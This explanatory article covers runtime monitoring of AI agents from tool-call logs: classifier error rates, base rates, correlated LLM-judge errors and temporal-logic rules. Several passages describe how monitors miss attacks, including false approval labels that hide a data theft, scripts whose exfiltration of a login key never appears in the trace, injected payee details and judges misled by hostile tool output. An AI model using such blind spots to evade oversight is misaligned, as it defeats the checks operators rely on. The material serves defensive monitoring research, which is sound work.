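# Runtime monitoring of AI agents from tool-call logs when the action classifier makes mistakes

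## What does a monitor read in a tool-call log, and where do its errors come from?

Runtime monitoring means checking what a system does while it runs, using the record it leaves. An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) with access to tools, such as a database query, an e-mail client and a command line, and its record consists mostly of tool calls. The agent carries out a task by choosing which tools to call, with what arguments and in what order. An action is one tool call, with its arguments and its result. A session is one run of an agent on one task, and a trace is the ordered record of the session's actions as the monitor reads it.

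A tool-call log usually omits the model's reasoning. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replay recorded agent runs through a monitor that reads messages, tool calls and tool results, but nothing inside the model. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) reduce the trace to a table of a kind that business-process analysts have long used. Each row is one timestamped tool call by one agent, with a run number that identifies the session.

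Three rows of such a table, from an invented session at an insurance company, might look like this:

| Time | Caller | Tool | Arguments | Result | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | claims agent | read_record | record 4471 (restricted) | 212 rows | none |
| 10:03 | claims agent | write_file | export.zip, rows from 4471 | file created | none |
| 10:07 | claims agent | send_email | export.zip, to an outside address | sent | none |

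The agent reads a restricted record (action A), packs it into a file (B) and sends the file outside the organisation (C). Company rules require an approval (P) before anyone sends restricted data outside, and no approval appears.

Real logs often contain less than the table lists. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies that the entry for a tool call should hold the tool's name, an identifier for the call where one exists, and the type of error if the call failed. Arguments and results are opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information, and there is no field for approval. A log that follows the defaults would therefore show that the claims agent sent an e-mail, but not the recipient or the attachment. Kekatos and colleagues propose a fuller entry of twelve fields, including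 the actor, the object, the recipient and an approval identifier.

The caller column lets a monitor detect when the wrong agent calls a tool. Fournier and colleagues ran a toy calculator application 290 times on the same sum. A "manager" agent had instructions to delegate the arithmetic and never call the tools itself, but it called them in most runs. Without a caller in each row, those calls would have looked like the calculator agent's normal work.

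### Two stages, from entries to a flag

None of the three rows is alarming on its own, because claims agents routinely read restricted records, create files and write to people outside the company. The session is harmful because the three actions happen in this order, they all use the same data, and P is absent. A behaviour is a multi-step pattern like this one, which may involve order, timing, shared data or a missing step.

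Kekatos and colleagues compare two sessions of a banking agent. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate session, the payee is a supplier whose account number came from the transaction lookup. In the attacked session, the account number appears only in an email that an attacker planted. Both sessions use the same sequence of tools and end with the same type of action, so they can be told apart only by where the account number came from.

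Most monitors work in two stages. First, an action classifier, which may be a set of rules, a trained model or an LLM acting as a judge, labels each entry, for example as "reads restricted data" or "sends data outside". A second stage then checks the labels for the behaviour and raises a flag, its verdict on the whole session, if it finds one. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded attack chains, one of which has four calls: search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. Their classifier gives the first two calls, which are read-only, no label, and labels the third "approval" and the fourth "destructive". The second stage checks for a destructive action with no earlier approval, so it raises no flag here. In another chain the only label is "export", with no approval, and the monitor raises a flag.

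This division keeps the second stage simple, but that stage receives only the labels, so it cannot recover anything the classifier drops or gets wrong. If the labels omit file names, for instance, the monitor cannot check that the file in action C is the file from action B. It therefore cannot distinguish the theft from a session in which the agent packs one file and mails a different one.

### Error rates for actions and for sessions

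Suppose that someone checks 1,000 actions by hand. Of these, 30 really are of type A, 20 of type B and 50 of type C, and the other 900 are none of these (approvals are left aside to keep the numbers small). A confusion matrix sets out, for each true type, the probability of each label:

| True type | Label A | Label B | Label C | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (30 actions) | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
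| B (20 actions) | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| C (50 actions) | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Other (900 actions) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The hit rate of a type is the probability that an action of that type receives its label. For C it is 0.90, since the classifier finds 45 of the 50. The false-positive rate is the probability that an action of any other type receives the label. For C it is 0.02, since one action of type B and 18 unrelated actions receive the label, out of 950 actions of other types. The label "sends data outside" is therefore applied to 64 actions and is wrong for 19 of them, nearly a third. Labels for rare types are often wrong even with a good classifier, because unrelated actions greatly outnumber actions of those types.

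Both of those rates describe single actions. Sessions need separate terms because small errors per action accumulate as a session gets longer. The base rate is the share of all sessions that contain the behaviour, so if 10 sessions in 1,000 contain it, the base rate is 1%. If the monitor flags 8 of those 10 sessions and 32 of the other 990, it has 2 misses and 32 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 8 out of 40, or 20%.

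### Where the errors come from

The crudest classifiers match keywords in tool names. Kekatos and colleagues counted a tool as an approval if its name contained certain strings, including "ack" (for "acknowledge"), which also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. Their rules also classified some read-only tools, whose names begin with "get" or "list", as approvals or financial actions. In the claims-agent example, a false approval of this kind just before the e-mail would be enough to hide the theft. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected both mistakes, their monitor flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, up from 61.6%, and 29.3% of harmless runs, down from 31.7%.

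They also tested the keyword rules against 54 tool names they had labelled by hand. The rules found 84% of the types in the human labels, and 90% of the types the rules assigned were correct. The errors were systematic, which matters more than their number. A keyword rule that assigns the wrong type to a tool name does so in every session, so a longer trace or a second pass doesn't correct the error. There is also no obviously right set of rules. On AgentDojo, a public collection of recorded agent runs with and without attacks, the share of harmless runs with a flag ranged from 26.0% to 43.9% across four mappings from tools to types.

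An LLM judge can read arguments and context, so a misleading tool name won't necessarily fool it. But it has difficulty working out what an action is for. An email to an outside address may be a leak, or it may be the claims agent answering the customer's own lawyer. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) lists further weaknesses from earlier work: LLM judges can give different answers on the same trace, overlook details, and be misled by hostile text in a tool's output, which they read as part of the trace.

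*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the most direct evidence on how far the labels can be trusted. Its taxonomy divides what agents do into 10 broad actions (planning, retrieval, executing and so on), 46 sub-actions and 120 fine categories. People and three recent models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used it to label short quotes from agent traces.

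| Level of the taxonomy | Two humans agree (90 quotes) | A model agrees with a human (36 quotes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 broad actions | 86% | 72–83% |
| 46 sub-actions | 48% | 61–69% |
| 120 fine categories | 30% | 31–36% |

The models do about as well as a second human would, at least on the two finer levels, though the quotes differ between the columns and 36 is a small sample. In the human column, two people who know the taxonomy gave the same fine label only 30% of the time. There is therefore hardly a true label for a classifier to match, and a hit rate measured against one person's answers depends as much on that person as on the classifier. A monitor that relies on fine distinctions between actions has this problem whatever model it uses.

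Gao and colleagues also compared the three models with one another on 523 passages that all three had picked out. The models all gave the same action and sub-action to 330 of them (63%). On the fine categories, their agreement was 0.65 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two humans scored 0.27 on the same categories, measured with the closely related Cohen's kappa. Part of the gap may come from the method, which excluded passages that only one or two of the models noticed. Still, the gap suggests that models can share a reading that people do not, so agreement among three model judges is weaker evidence than it seems.

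These labels differ somewhat from the ones a security monitor needs, because the taxonomy covers reasoning as well as tool calls. Whether an action "sends data outside" is probably easier to decide than whether it is "analysing" or "inferring". Clear definitions also help. Two of the researchers labelled sentences from research papers and reached a kappa of 0.53 on the broad actions. They then spent about an hour and a half writing explicit rules for borderline cases, and reached 0.87 on 20 new sentences. That is a small sample, but one would expect clearer rules to improve agreement.

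Better definitions don't help when a log entry omits most of what happened. When an agent runs a script, the trace contains one command, but the script may open dozens of files. To capture this activity, Bühler and colleagues built AgentSpy, which runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the system calls made by the agent and every process it starts. System calls are the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a host. In one session, the agent's task was to find fabricated references in a bibliography. The trace showed a single action with a few lines of code, while the system calls showed 35 connections to Crossref, a registry of publications, to look up seven titles.

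That case was harmless, but their worked example of an attack follows the same pattern. The trace shows one successful call to a script with the innocent name sync_cache.sh, while the system calls show a program opening the user's private login key and then connecting to an unknown host. For the claims agent, A, B and C would all fall inside one entry labeled "runs a script".

Bühler and colleagues tested detection on five attacks in which an instruction file directs the agent to a malicious script. They ran each attack five times with the instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 sessions with the instruction. Fixed rules over the system calls flagged 14 of those 18 and raised no false alarms in the other 32 sessions. All four misses came from one attack, in which the script added a hostile address to the settings of Git, a tool for sharing code.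 The change stayed inside the folder where the agent was allowed to write, and no rule covered it.

The result shows that the lower-level record contains enough information to catch most of these attacks. The experiment did not test a monitor with only the tool-call trace, so we don't know how many attacks one would have caught. The 14 out of 18 figure also depends heavily on which attacks the researchers chose, because they used only one per category.

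Some actions leave no log entry. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add recording by hand for tool calls that automatic recording does not cover, and a developer who forgets leaves a gap that nobody sees. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe gaps that arise because keeping every call is expensive and because the data sits with several companies that do not share it. They advise logging selectively, with most of the detail for high-risk uses, and point to network security, where operators may record one packet in a thousand. This is a sensible way to control costs, but it is risky when a monitor has to detect a three-step behaviour, because losing any one step breaks the pattern. Approvals are especially easy to lose, since a manager may give one by telephone or in a chat that the log does not cover, and public benchmark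 traces rarely contain any.

### Wrong labels and missing events

Each of these failures leaves the second stage with either a wrong label on an entry or no label for an event that happened. The script that reads, packs and sends counts as a case of missing events, even though it left an entry, because one label cannot represent three actions.

A wrong label and a missing log entry can have the same effect on whether the monitor raises a flag. If the e-mail is labelled "writes a file", the monitor misses the theft, just as it would if the e-mail had never reached the log. A missing approval instead causes a false alarm on an authorised transfer, while a false approval, like those from the "ack" rule, causes a miss.

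However, wrong labels and missing events need different remedies. A mislabelled entry still has its tool name and perhaps its arguments, so a monitor can treat the label as uncertain and use the confusion matrix to infer the probable true type. Anyone can estimate that matrix by labelling a sample of the log by hand. A missing event leaves no entry to reinterpret, so the monitor has to allow for the possibility that a step of the behaviour went unrecorded. Hand-labelling can't show how often this happens, because the sample comes from the same incomplete log. Estimating that rate requires a second record of the same sessions, such as the system calls.

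The two attacks from AgentSpy illustrate this distinction. The system-call record included the change to the Git settings, but no rule matched it. A new rule would catch it next time, as Bühler and colleagues suggest. The theft of the login key is absent from the tool-call trace, so no rule over that trace can recover the name of the file or host.

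## How does a small error per action grow over a long session?

Suppose each of the claims agent's sessions has 200 actions, and the action classifier has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 for every label. Suppose also that its errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one action doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. Real classifiers' errors aren't independent, but this assumption keeps the arithmetic simple and gives a baseline to compare real errors with.

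### A flag on any single label

In an ordinary session of 200 actions, the agent never reads or packs a restricted record or sends anything outside. If the classifier wrongly applies the label "sends data outside" to 1% of actions, a monitor that flags every appearance of that label has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, chance of raising no flag. The other 87% of these harmless sessions end in a false alarm. For a false-positive rate p and a session of n actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance of at least one false approval, which keeps a rule from raising a flag.

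Researchers use this rule to score monitors. In the tests of *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before they run, a session counts as flagged if any step triggers an intervention. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applies the formula to a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate at each opportunity to raise an alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 40% after 10 opportunities and 64% after 20.

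The problem remains even at a much lower error rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's tool calls and blocks the dangerous ones. On 10,000 real calls by the company's employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If errors were independent, 55% of sessions with 200 harmless calls would contain at least one wrong block. Anthropic acknowledges that ending the session at every false positive would be a serious problem for long tasks, so after a block the agent only has to retry.

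The 55% is probably too high for typical use. At Gusto, a customer mentioned in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about 10% of sessions contain a block, correct or wrong. Gusto's sessions may be short, since a 0.4% error rate would put a wrong block in about 10% of 26-call sessions. Or the wrong blocks may be concentrated in a few sessions, which the formula doesn't account for.

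The chance of missing a behaviour depends on its length, not on the length of the session. A classifier that labels each step correctly 95% of the time will label all three steps of a theft correctly with probability 0.95³, or 86%. For a behaviour of k steps the probability is 0.95ᵏ, which falls to 60% at 10 steps. A monitor that must detect every step of a long behaviour will therefore miss a large share of real cases.

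### Three labels in order

A monitor can reduce false alarms by flagging a session only if A, B and C appear in that order, with any number of other actions between them. The chance that three given actions carry the false labels A, B and C is 0.01³, or one in a million, but a long session contains many sets of three actions, so false alarms may still occur.

However, a session of 200 actions offers about 1.3 million ways to choose three actions in order. The monitor checks for one label at a time, first A, then B on a later action, then C on a later action still. Each action has a 0.01 probability of being given the label being checked for by mistake. A false alarm requires at least three such errors in 200 actions, so its exact probability follows from the binomial distribution. The probability of no such errors is 13.4%, of exactly one is 27.1%, and of exactly two is 27.2%. The remaining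 32.3% of harmless sessions raise a false alarm.

Improving the classifier reduces false alarms far more when an alarm requires three labels in order than when it requires only one, because a false alarm then takes three separate mistakes. If the false-positive rate falls tenfold to 0.001, the same calculation gives a false-alarm probability of 0.11%, almost 300 times lower. When the expected number of false labels, np, is well below 1, the probability of k of them in order is roughly (np)ᵏ/k!. For three steps, this probability is proportional to the cube of the error rate and the cube of the session length, so a monitor that works well on short test sessions can fail on long ones.

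Requiring the three labels to fall on consecutive actions also reduces chance matches. The pattern can then start in only 198 places, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, so even at the original error rate the monitor raises a false alarm in only about 0.02% of harmless sessions. This probability grows in proportion to the session's length.

| Actions in the session | Any one label, rate 0.01 | A, B, C in order, rate 0.01 | A, B, C in order, rate 0.001 | A, B, C adjacent, rate 0.01 |
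|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 0.10% | 0.0001% | 0.002% |
| 50 | 39% | 1.4% | 0.002% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 63% | 7.9% | 0.015% | 0.010% |
| 200 | 87% | 32% | 0.11% | 0.020% |
| 500 | 99% | 88% | 1.4% | 0.050% |

These figures assume sessions with no real A, B or C, so they understate the risk of false alarms in harmless sessions that contain one. If a harmless session starts with a routine read of a restricted record, and the classifier labels it correctly, only two mistakes are needed to trigger a false alarm. The chance of a false alarm then rises from 32% to 59%, or from 0.11% to 1.7% with the better classifier. In general, it takes fewer errors to trigger a false alarm when more of the steps in the monitored behaviour are things that agents do routinely.

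The adjacency rule catches a theft only if its three steps come one right after another. It would miss an agent that checks a customer's address between packing the file and sending it, or an attacker who adds one pointless call between steps. A compromise is to require that all three steps occur in order within 10 consecutive actions. At a false-positive rate of 0.01, this gives false alarms in at most 0.7% of harmless sessions, far fewer than with no limit but about 35 times as many as with strict adjacency.

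### Rare behaviour and the base rate

Whether a false-alarm probability of 0.11% is good enough depends on how rare the behaviour is. Let the base rate be 1 in 1,000 and imagine a million sessions. A thousand contain a theft, and the monitor recognises all three steps in 857 of them. The other 999,000 are harmless, and a 32% chance of a false alarm turns about 323,000 of them into flags. Precision is 857 out of roughly 324,000, or 0.26%. (A stray false label can fill in for a missed step, so the monitor will flag some of the other 143 thefts as well, but even if it flagged them all precision would only reach 0.31%.)

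This is an instance of Bayes' rule. With a base rate b, a probability h of flagging a session that contains the behaviour and a probability f of flagging one that does not,

precision = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

With the better classifier, f is 0.11%, false alarms fall to about 1,130, and precision is 43%. If the rule requires the steps to be adjacent, and they always are in real thefts, the original classifier produces about 200 false alarms and precision is 81%. If half of all real thefts have something between the steps, the adjacent rule finds only half as many and its precision drops to 68%. The 10-action window gives a precision of about 11%.

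The likelihood ratio of a flag, h/f, measures how strongly the flag counts as evidence, regardless of the base rate. It multiplies the odds that the session contains the behaviour. Here those odds start at 1 to 999, so a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 999 to be as likely right as wrong. A flag from the ordered rule with the original classifier has a ratio of 2.7, which is very weak evidence. With the better classifier the ratio is about 760, and under the adjacent rule it is about 4,300.

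*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the best-known source of the argument in computer security. It starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. The fallacy is to ignore how rare the disease is and read the 99% as the chance of illness.

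Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about 10 records, so only about 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion. For two-thirds of its alarms to be correct, even a detector that catches all of these records needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 per record. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are correct. Missing some intrusion records matters much less. If the detector catches 70% of them instead of all, at the stricter false-positive rate, the share of correct alarms falls only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector more than the ability to recognise intrusions.

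The claims agent's figures are close to Axelsson's. With one theft in 1,000 sessions, and three harmful actions among that session's 200, about 1 action in 67,000 belongs to a theft. A monitor that judged actions one at a time would face almost the same odds as Axelsson's detector. A multi-step monitor can do better because it raises a flag only when several labels coincide. Axelsson himself noted that an intruder who poses as a legitimate user may affect many more than 10 records, and that his scenario fits such cases less well.

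Published tests of agent monitors often contain far more harmful sessions than real use would. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the pooled test runs were failures and precision was between 0.97 and 0.99. If only 1% of runs failed, one of its detectors would have a precision of 0.06 at a 10% false-alarm rate. *StepShield* (2026) calculates a precision of 0.60 for an LLM judge at a base rate of 8.1%, which it describes as realistic. With the same error rates, precision would fall to 0.017 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. A base rate of 8.1% seems too high for an ordinary company's agents, though it may be realistic for an agent under constant attack.

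A monitor's precision also depends on the kind of harmless sessions it checks. A detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. A company whose agents often send files to outside lawyers would have many hard negatives, so its monitor would have lower precision than an estimate based on ordinary sessions.

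Low precision also affects the people who read the flags. Based on studies of control rooms in power stations and mills, Axelsson thought most operators would lose faith in a system long before half of its alarms were false, but he had no experiments from computer security. Anthropic describes a related study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's commands, including a clearly dangerous one that the researchers had swapped in. Only 13.6% of the testers refused the dangerous command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. These were routine permission requests, not flags, and the company was arguing for replacing them, but the decline is what one would expect if people stop reading warnings that are nearly always harmless.

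### Errors that come together

So far we have treated errors as independent, but real errors seldom are. Keyword rules repeat the same mistakes, and an LLM judge that misinterprets the task may keep misclassifying actions until the session ends.

A standard way to measure the effect is the effective sample size. Suppose that someone averages n judgements, each with variance v, and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, while an average of m independent judgements has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives

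m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten judgements with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent ones. Adding more judgements with the same correlation can never raise this number above 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here. Even a weak correlation matters over a long session. At ρ = 0.05, the error rate over 200 actions varies as much from session to session as it would over about 18 independent actions.

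The effective sample size describes how widely an average varies, but it does not give the probability of a false alarm, which depends on how the errors are distributed over sessions. Gao notes that without any assumption about dependence, the chance of at least one false label in a session lies between p and the smaller of np and 1. For 200 actions and a false-positive rate of 0.01, the range is 1% to 100%. The chance is lowest if all the errors fall in the same few sessions and highest if they are spread as evenly as possible.

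Suppose instead that the errors cluster. In 10% of sessions the false-positive rate is 0.1 for every label, perhaps because those sessions use a tool whose calls the classifier often mislabels, and in the other 90% it is zero. The average is still 0.01. Each session with errors contains about 20 false labels of each type, so it almost certainly contains A, B and C in order, and the other sessions are never flagged. False alarms fall from 32% of harmless sessions to 10%.

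With the better classifier, clustering has the opposite effect. If its average rate of 0.001 comes from 1% of sessions with a rate of 0.1, nearly all of those sessions raise a false alarm, and the share of all sessions with a false alarm rises from 0.11% to 1%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision drops from 43% to 8%. Less extreme clustering also increases false alarms, to 0.39% of sessions if half have a rate of 0.002 and half have a rate of zero.

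Clustering thus lowers false alarms when errors are common and raises them when errors are rare. If false labels are common, clustering may put 20 of each type in one session, where one of each is enough for a false alarm, and leave fewer for other sessions. If they are rare, the three that a false alarm needs seldom fall in the same session unless errors cluster. For a three-step behaviour, the effect reverses at about two expected false labels of each type per session. Because a good classifier rarely makes errors, a calculation that assumes they are independent underestimates its false alarms when they cluster.

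The false-alarm rate also depends on whether errors in different labels cluster in the same sessions. A rule that misclassifies one tool as an e-mail client produces many false Cs but no false As. If A, B and C each had their own 10% of bad sessions, chosen independently, only 0.1% of sessions would be bad for all three, and the false-alarm rate would fall to that level. The pattern is most vulnerable to a single cause that corrupts every label at once, such as a judge that follows a hostile instruction in a tool's output.

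Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured the clustering of false positives in a related setting. One agent pressed another to reveal a secret, such as an access token, and a small classifier scored the second agent's internal activations before each reply or tool call. The threshold was meant to flag 5% of harmless calls. Sessions in which the second agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls. If errors were independent, 69% of these sessions would have had at least one false positive, but only 59% did.

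Raghav attributes the gap to flags clustering in the same sessions. Some of it may come from differences in session length, because applying the formula to the median length can give a higher figure than averaging over short and long sessions. On the other hand, the classifier actually flagged 5.5% of the harmless calls, and at that rate independent errors would put a false positive in 73% of sessions. Either way, the clustering was moderate, and most of these harmless sessions still contained a false positive. To cut that share to about one in 20, Raghav had to raise the threshold so far that the classifier caught only 26% of the leaking sessions.

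Errors do not always cluster. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) examines a two-step security pipeline in which each step outputs a set of possible answers. In one configuration, the right answer was missing from the set in 4.9% of cases at one step and 5.2% at the other, and at least one step failed in 10.0% of cases. If the failures were independent, the expected rate would be 9.8%, so independence was a good approximation there. The paper advises operators to estimate the coupling between steps on validation data, which is sensible because the coupling varies so much.

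Estimating how false positives cluster within sessions requires labelling whole sessions from start to finish. Hand-labelling 1,000 actions drawn at random from the whole log gives a fair estimate of the average false-positive rate, but the sample contains too few pairs of actions from the same session to measure clustering well.

Dependence between errors has less effect on misses when the behaviour has few steps. With a hit rate of 0.95 per step, the chance of labelling all three steps of a theft correctly is between 85% and 95%, however the errors are related, and 86% if they are independent. For 10 steps, the range is 50% to 95%. At a given hit rate, misses that tend to occur together improve detection because fewer thefts then contain a misread step. The calculation assumes that the hit rate holds for real attacks, but an attacker who disguises every step could push it well below 0.95.

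Anthropic's coding agent is stopped and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. With a 0.4% false-positive rate and independent errors, three wrong blocks in a row would occur in about one 200-call session in 80,000. This estimate depends heavily on the errors being independent. An agent that has just had a harmless command blocked will often try a similar one, and the classifier may well block that too, so the true rate is probably higher.

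### Judges that make the same mistakes

Having a second judge label each action seems like an easy way to reduce false positives. If two LLM judges each have a false-positive rate of 0.01 and err independently, they will both put the same false label on only one action in 10,000. The ordered rule would then raise a false alarm in fewer than one in 700,000 sessions of 200 actions.

Language models do not err independently, though. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Some agreement above chance is expected,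 because some wrong options are more plausible than others to people and models alike. But that doesn't explain why models from the same company shared more errors, or why more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Kim and colleagues also had the models grade one another, and found that a judge overrates models weaker than itself because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how far two models' mistakes overlap, and also found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. These results suggest some caution about using the same model as the agent and as the monitor's judge. If the claims agent mistakes an outside address for an internal one, a judge built on the same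 model may well do so too.

More recent studies express the loss in terms of effective sample size. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could not raise that figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their votes had been independent.

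Kohli tried established methods of combining the votes that weight each judge by its accuracy or use its confusion matrix. Across four datasets, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and an independent panel's. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the sample deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But the labels of agent actions are often ambiguous in the same way, so the comparison with monitors is still fair.

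This still seems to matter with the best current models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five smaller open-weight models. The three together were worth only 1.4 independent judges, and they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

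A correlation of that size removes most of the benefit of a second judge. The probability that two judges with false-positive rate p and correlation ρ both mislabel an action is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.56, that is 0.0056, so the second judge confirms more than half of the first one's false labels. The ordered rule then raises false alarms in about 10% of harmless sessions, compared with 32% for one judge and one in 700,000 for two independent judges. Nobody has shown that the correlation is also 0.56 for labelling tool calls, and it may be lower where the definitions are clear. But an operator who assumes it is zero could underestimate the false-alarm rate by a factor of tens of thousands.

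Mixing strong and weak models reduces the correlation. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between a frontier model and a smaller open-weight one, and a panel of 11 models of both kinds was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But the panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. The smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so including them lowered the panel's accuracy. If a monitor acts only when two judges agree, a weak second judge would remove many false labels, but the monitor would miss every real step that judge failed to recognise.

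## How do temporal logics describe a multi-step behaviour, and what does a wrong label do to the verdict?

The rule "flag a session if A, B and C appear in that order" leaves out the approval, P, and doesn't check that all three actions concern the same data. Temporal logic is a notation for stating such conditions exactly, so that a program can check them against a trace. Its most common form, linear temporal logic (LTL), treats a trace as a sequence of actions, each with the labels the classifier gave it. LTL combines labels with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and has operators that refer to other actions in the sequence. Below, φ and ψ stand for any label or formula.

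| Operator | It holds at an action if |
|---|---|
| ○φ, "next" | there is a next action and φ holds there |
| ◇φ, "eventually" | φ holds at this action or a later one |
| □φ, "always" | φ holds at this action and every later one |
| φ U ψ, "until" | ψ holds at this action or a later one, and φ holds at every action before that |
| ◆φ, "once" | φ holds at this action or an earlier one |

The rule that A, B and C appear in order is ◇(A ∧ ○◇(B ∧ ○◇C)): at some point there is an A, some time after it a B, and some time after that a C. The full theft, with no approval at any point before the e-mail, is

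¬P U (A ∧ (¬P U (B ∧ (¬P U C)))).

In words, there is no approval until A, none from there until B, and none from there until C.

Logicians first defined LTL for traces that never end, but an agent's session ends, and its last action has no next one. The finite-trace version therefore has two kinds of "next", as Herd, Kelly and Stolle explain in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*. At the last action, the strong kind is false and the weak kind is true. The table uses the strong kind. "Eventually" relies on the strong kind and "always" on the weak one. So if the session ends before the agent sends the file, the theft has not occurred, and if it ends without any e-mail, a ban on e-mails has held.

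While a session is still running, a monitor usually gives one of three verdicts. The formula is satisfied if it will hold however the session continues, violated if it will fail however the session continues, and otherwise undetermined. The monitor raises a flag when the theft formula is satisfied or when a rule that the agent must follow is violated.

Some formulas can stay undetermined forever, though formulas about only the past and present cannot. For example, a monitor can never settle "every file that the agent opens is eventually closed", because the agent may always close the file later or open another. Mascle, Neider and colleagues note in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* that 44% of the formulas in an earlier set of experiments have this problem on endless traces.

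### The past, time limits and data

The operator "once" (◆) belongs to past-time LTL. The company's rule that every external send requires an earlier approval becomes □(C → ◆P), and the theft becomes the condition C ∧ ◆(B ∧ ◆A) ∧ ¬◆P, which the monitor checks at each send. Past operators don't let a monitor detect any new behaviours, since such formulas can be rewritten with future operators alone. But the past form is often shorter and closer to how people write policies, and the monitor can evaluate it at the moment of each send. This takes very little memory, because for ◆P the monitor only stores whether P has appeared so far.

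Neither form can express that the file in action C is the file from action B, or that an approval has expired. Metric first-order temporal logic adds variables for data and time limits on the operators. In this logic, the theft might be:

send(f, x) ∧ ◆[0, 1 h] (pack(r, f) ∧ ◆ read(r)) ∧ ¬◆[0, 24 h] approve(f, x)

The monitor flags a send if the agent is sending a file f to an outside address x, it packed a record r into f within the last hour after reading r, and nobody approved sending f to x in the last 24 hours. The tool MonPoly checks formulas in this logic, and researchers have also run it on recorded agent traces.

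The added precision requires each log entry to contain the file name and the recipient. The monitor also has to keep a record of every file and approval that might still matter. Time limits reduce the memory this needs, because the monitor can discard an approval after 24 hours.

### Checking a formula one action at a time

A monitor doesn't need to reread the whole trace after each action. It can rewrite the formula into whatever the rest of the session must still satisfy, a technique called formula progression. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use it in a monitor called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). After each action, TRAC applies these rules:

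- A label becomes true if the action has it, and false if it doesn't.
- ○φ becomes φ.
- ◇φ becomes "φ progressed, or ◇φ".
- □φ becomes "φ progressed, and □φ".
- φ U ψ becomes "ψ progressed, or both φ progressed and φ U ψ".

For the claims agent's theft, after simplification, the steps are:

| Action | Label | What the rest of the session must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | ¬P U (A ∧ (¬P U (B ∧ (¬P U C)))) |
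| read_record | A | ¬P U (B ∧ (¬P U C)) |
| write_file | B | ¬P U C |
| send_email | C | true |

The monitor raises a flag when the formula becomes "true". Unrelated actions leave the formula unchanged, so any number of them can come between the steps. An approval at any point before the e-mail turns the formula into "false", and the monitor can't raise a flag for the rest of that session.

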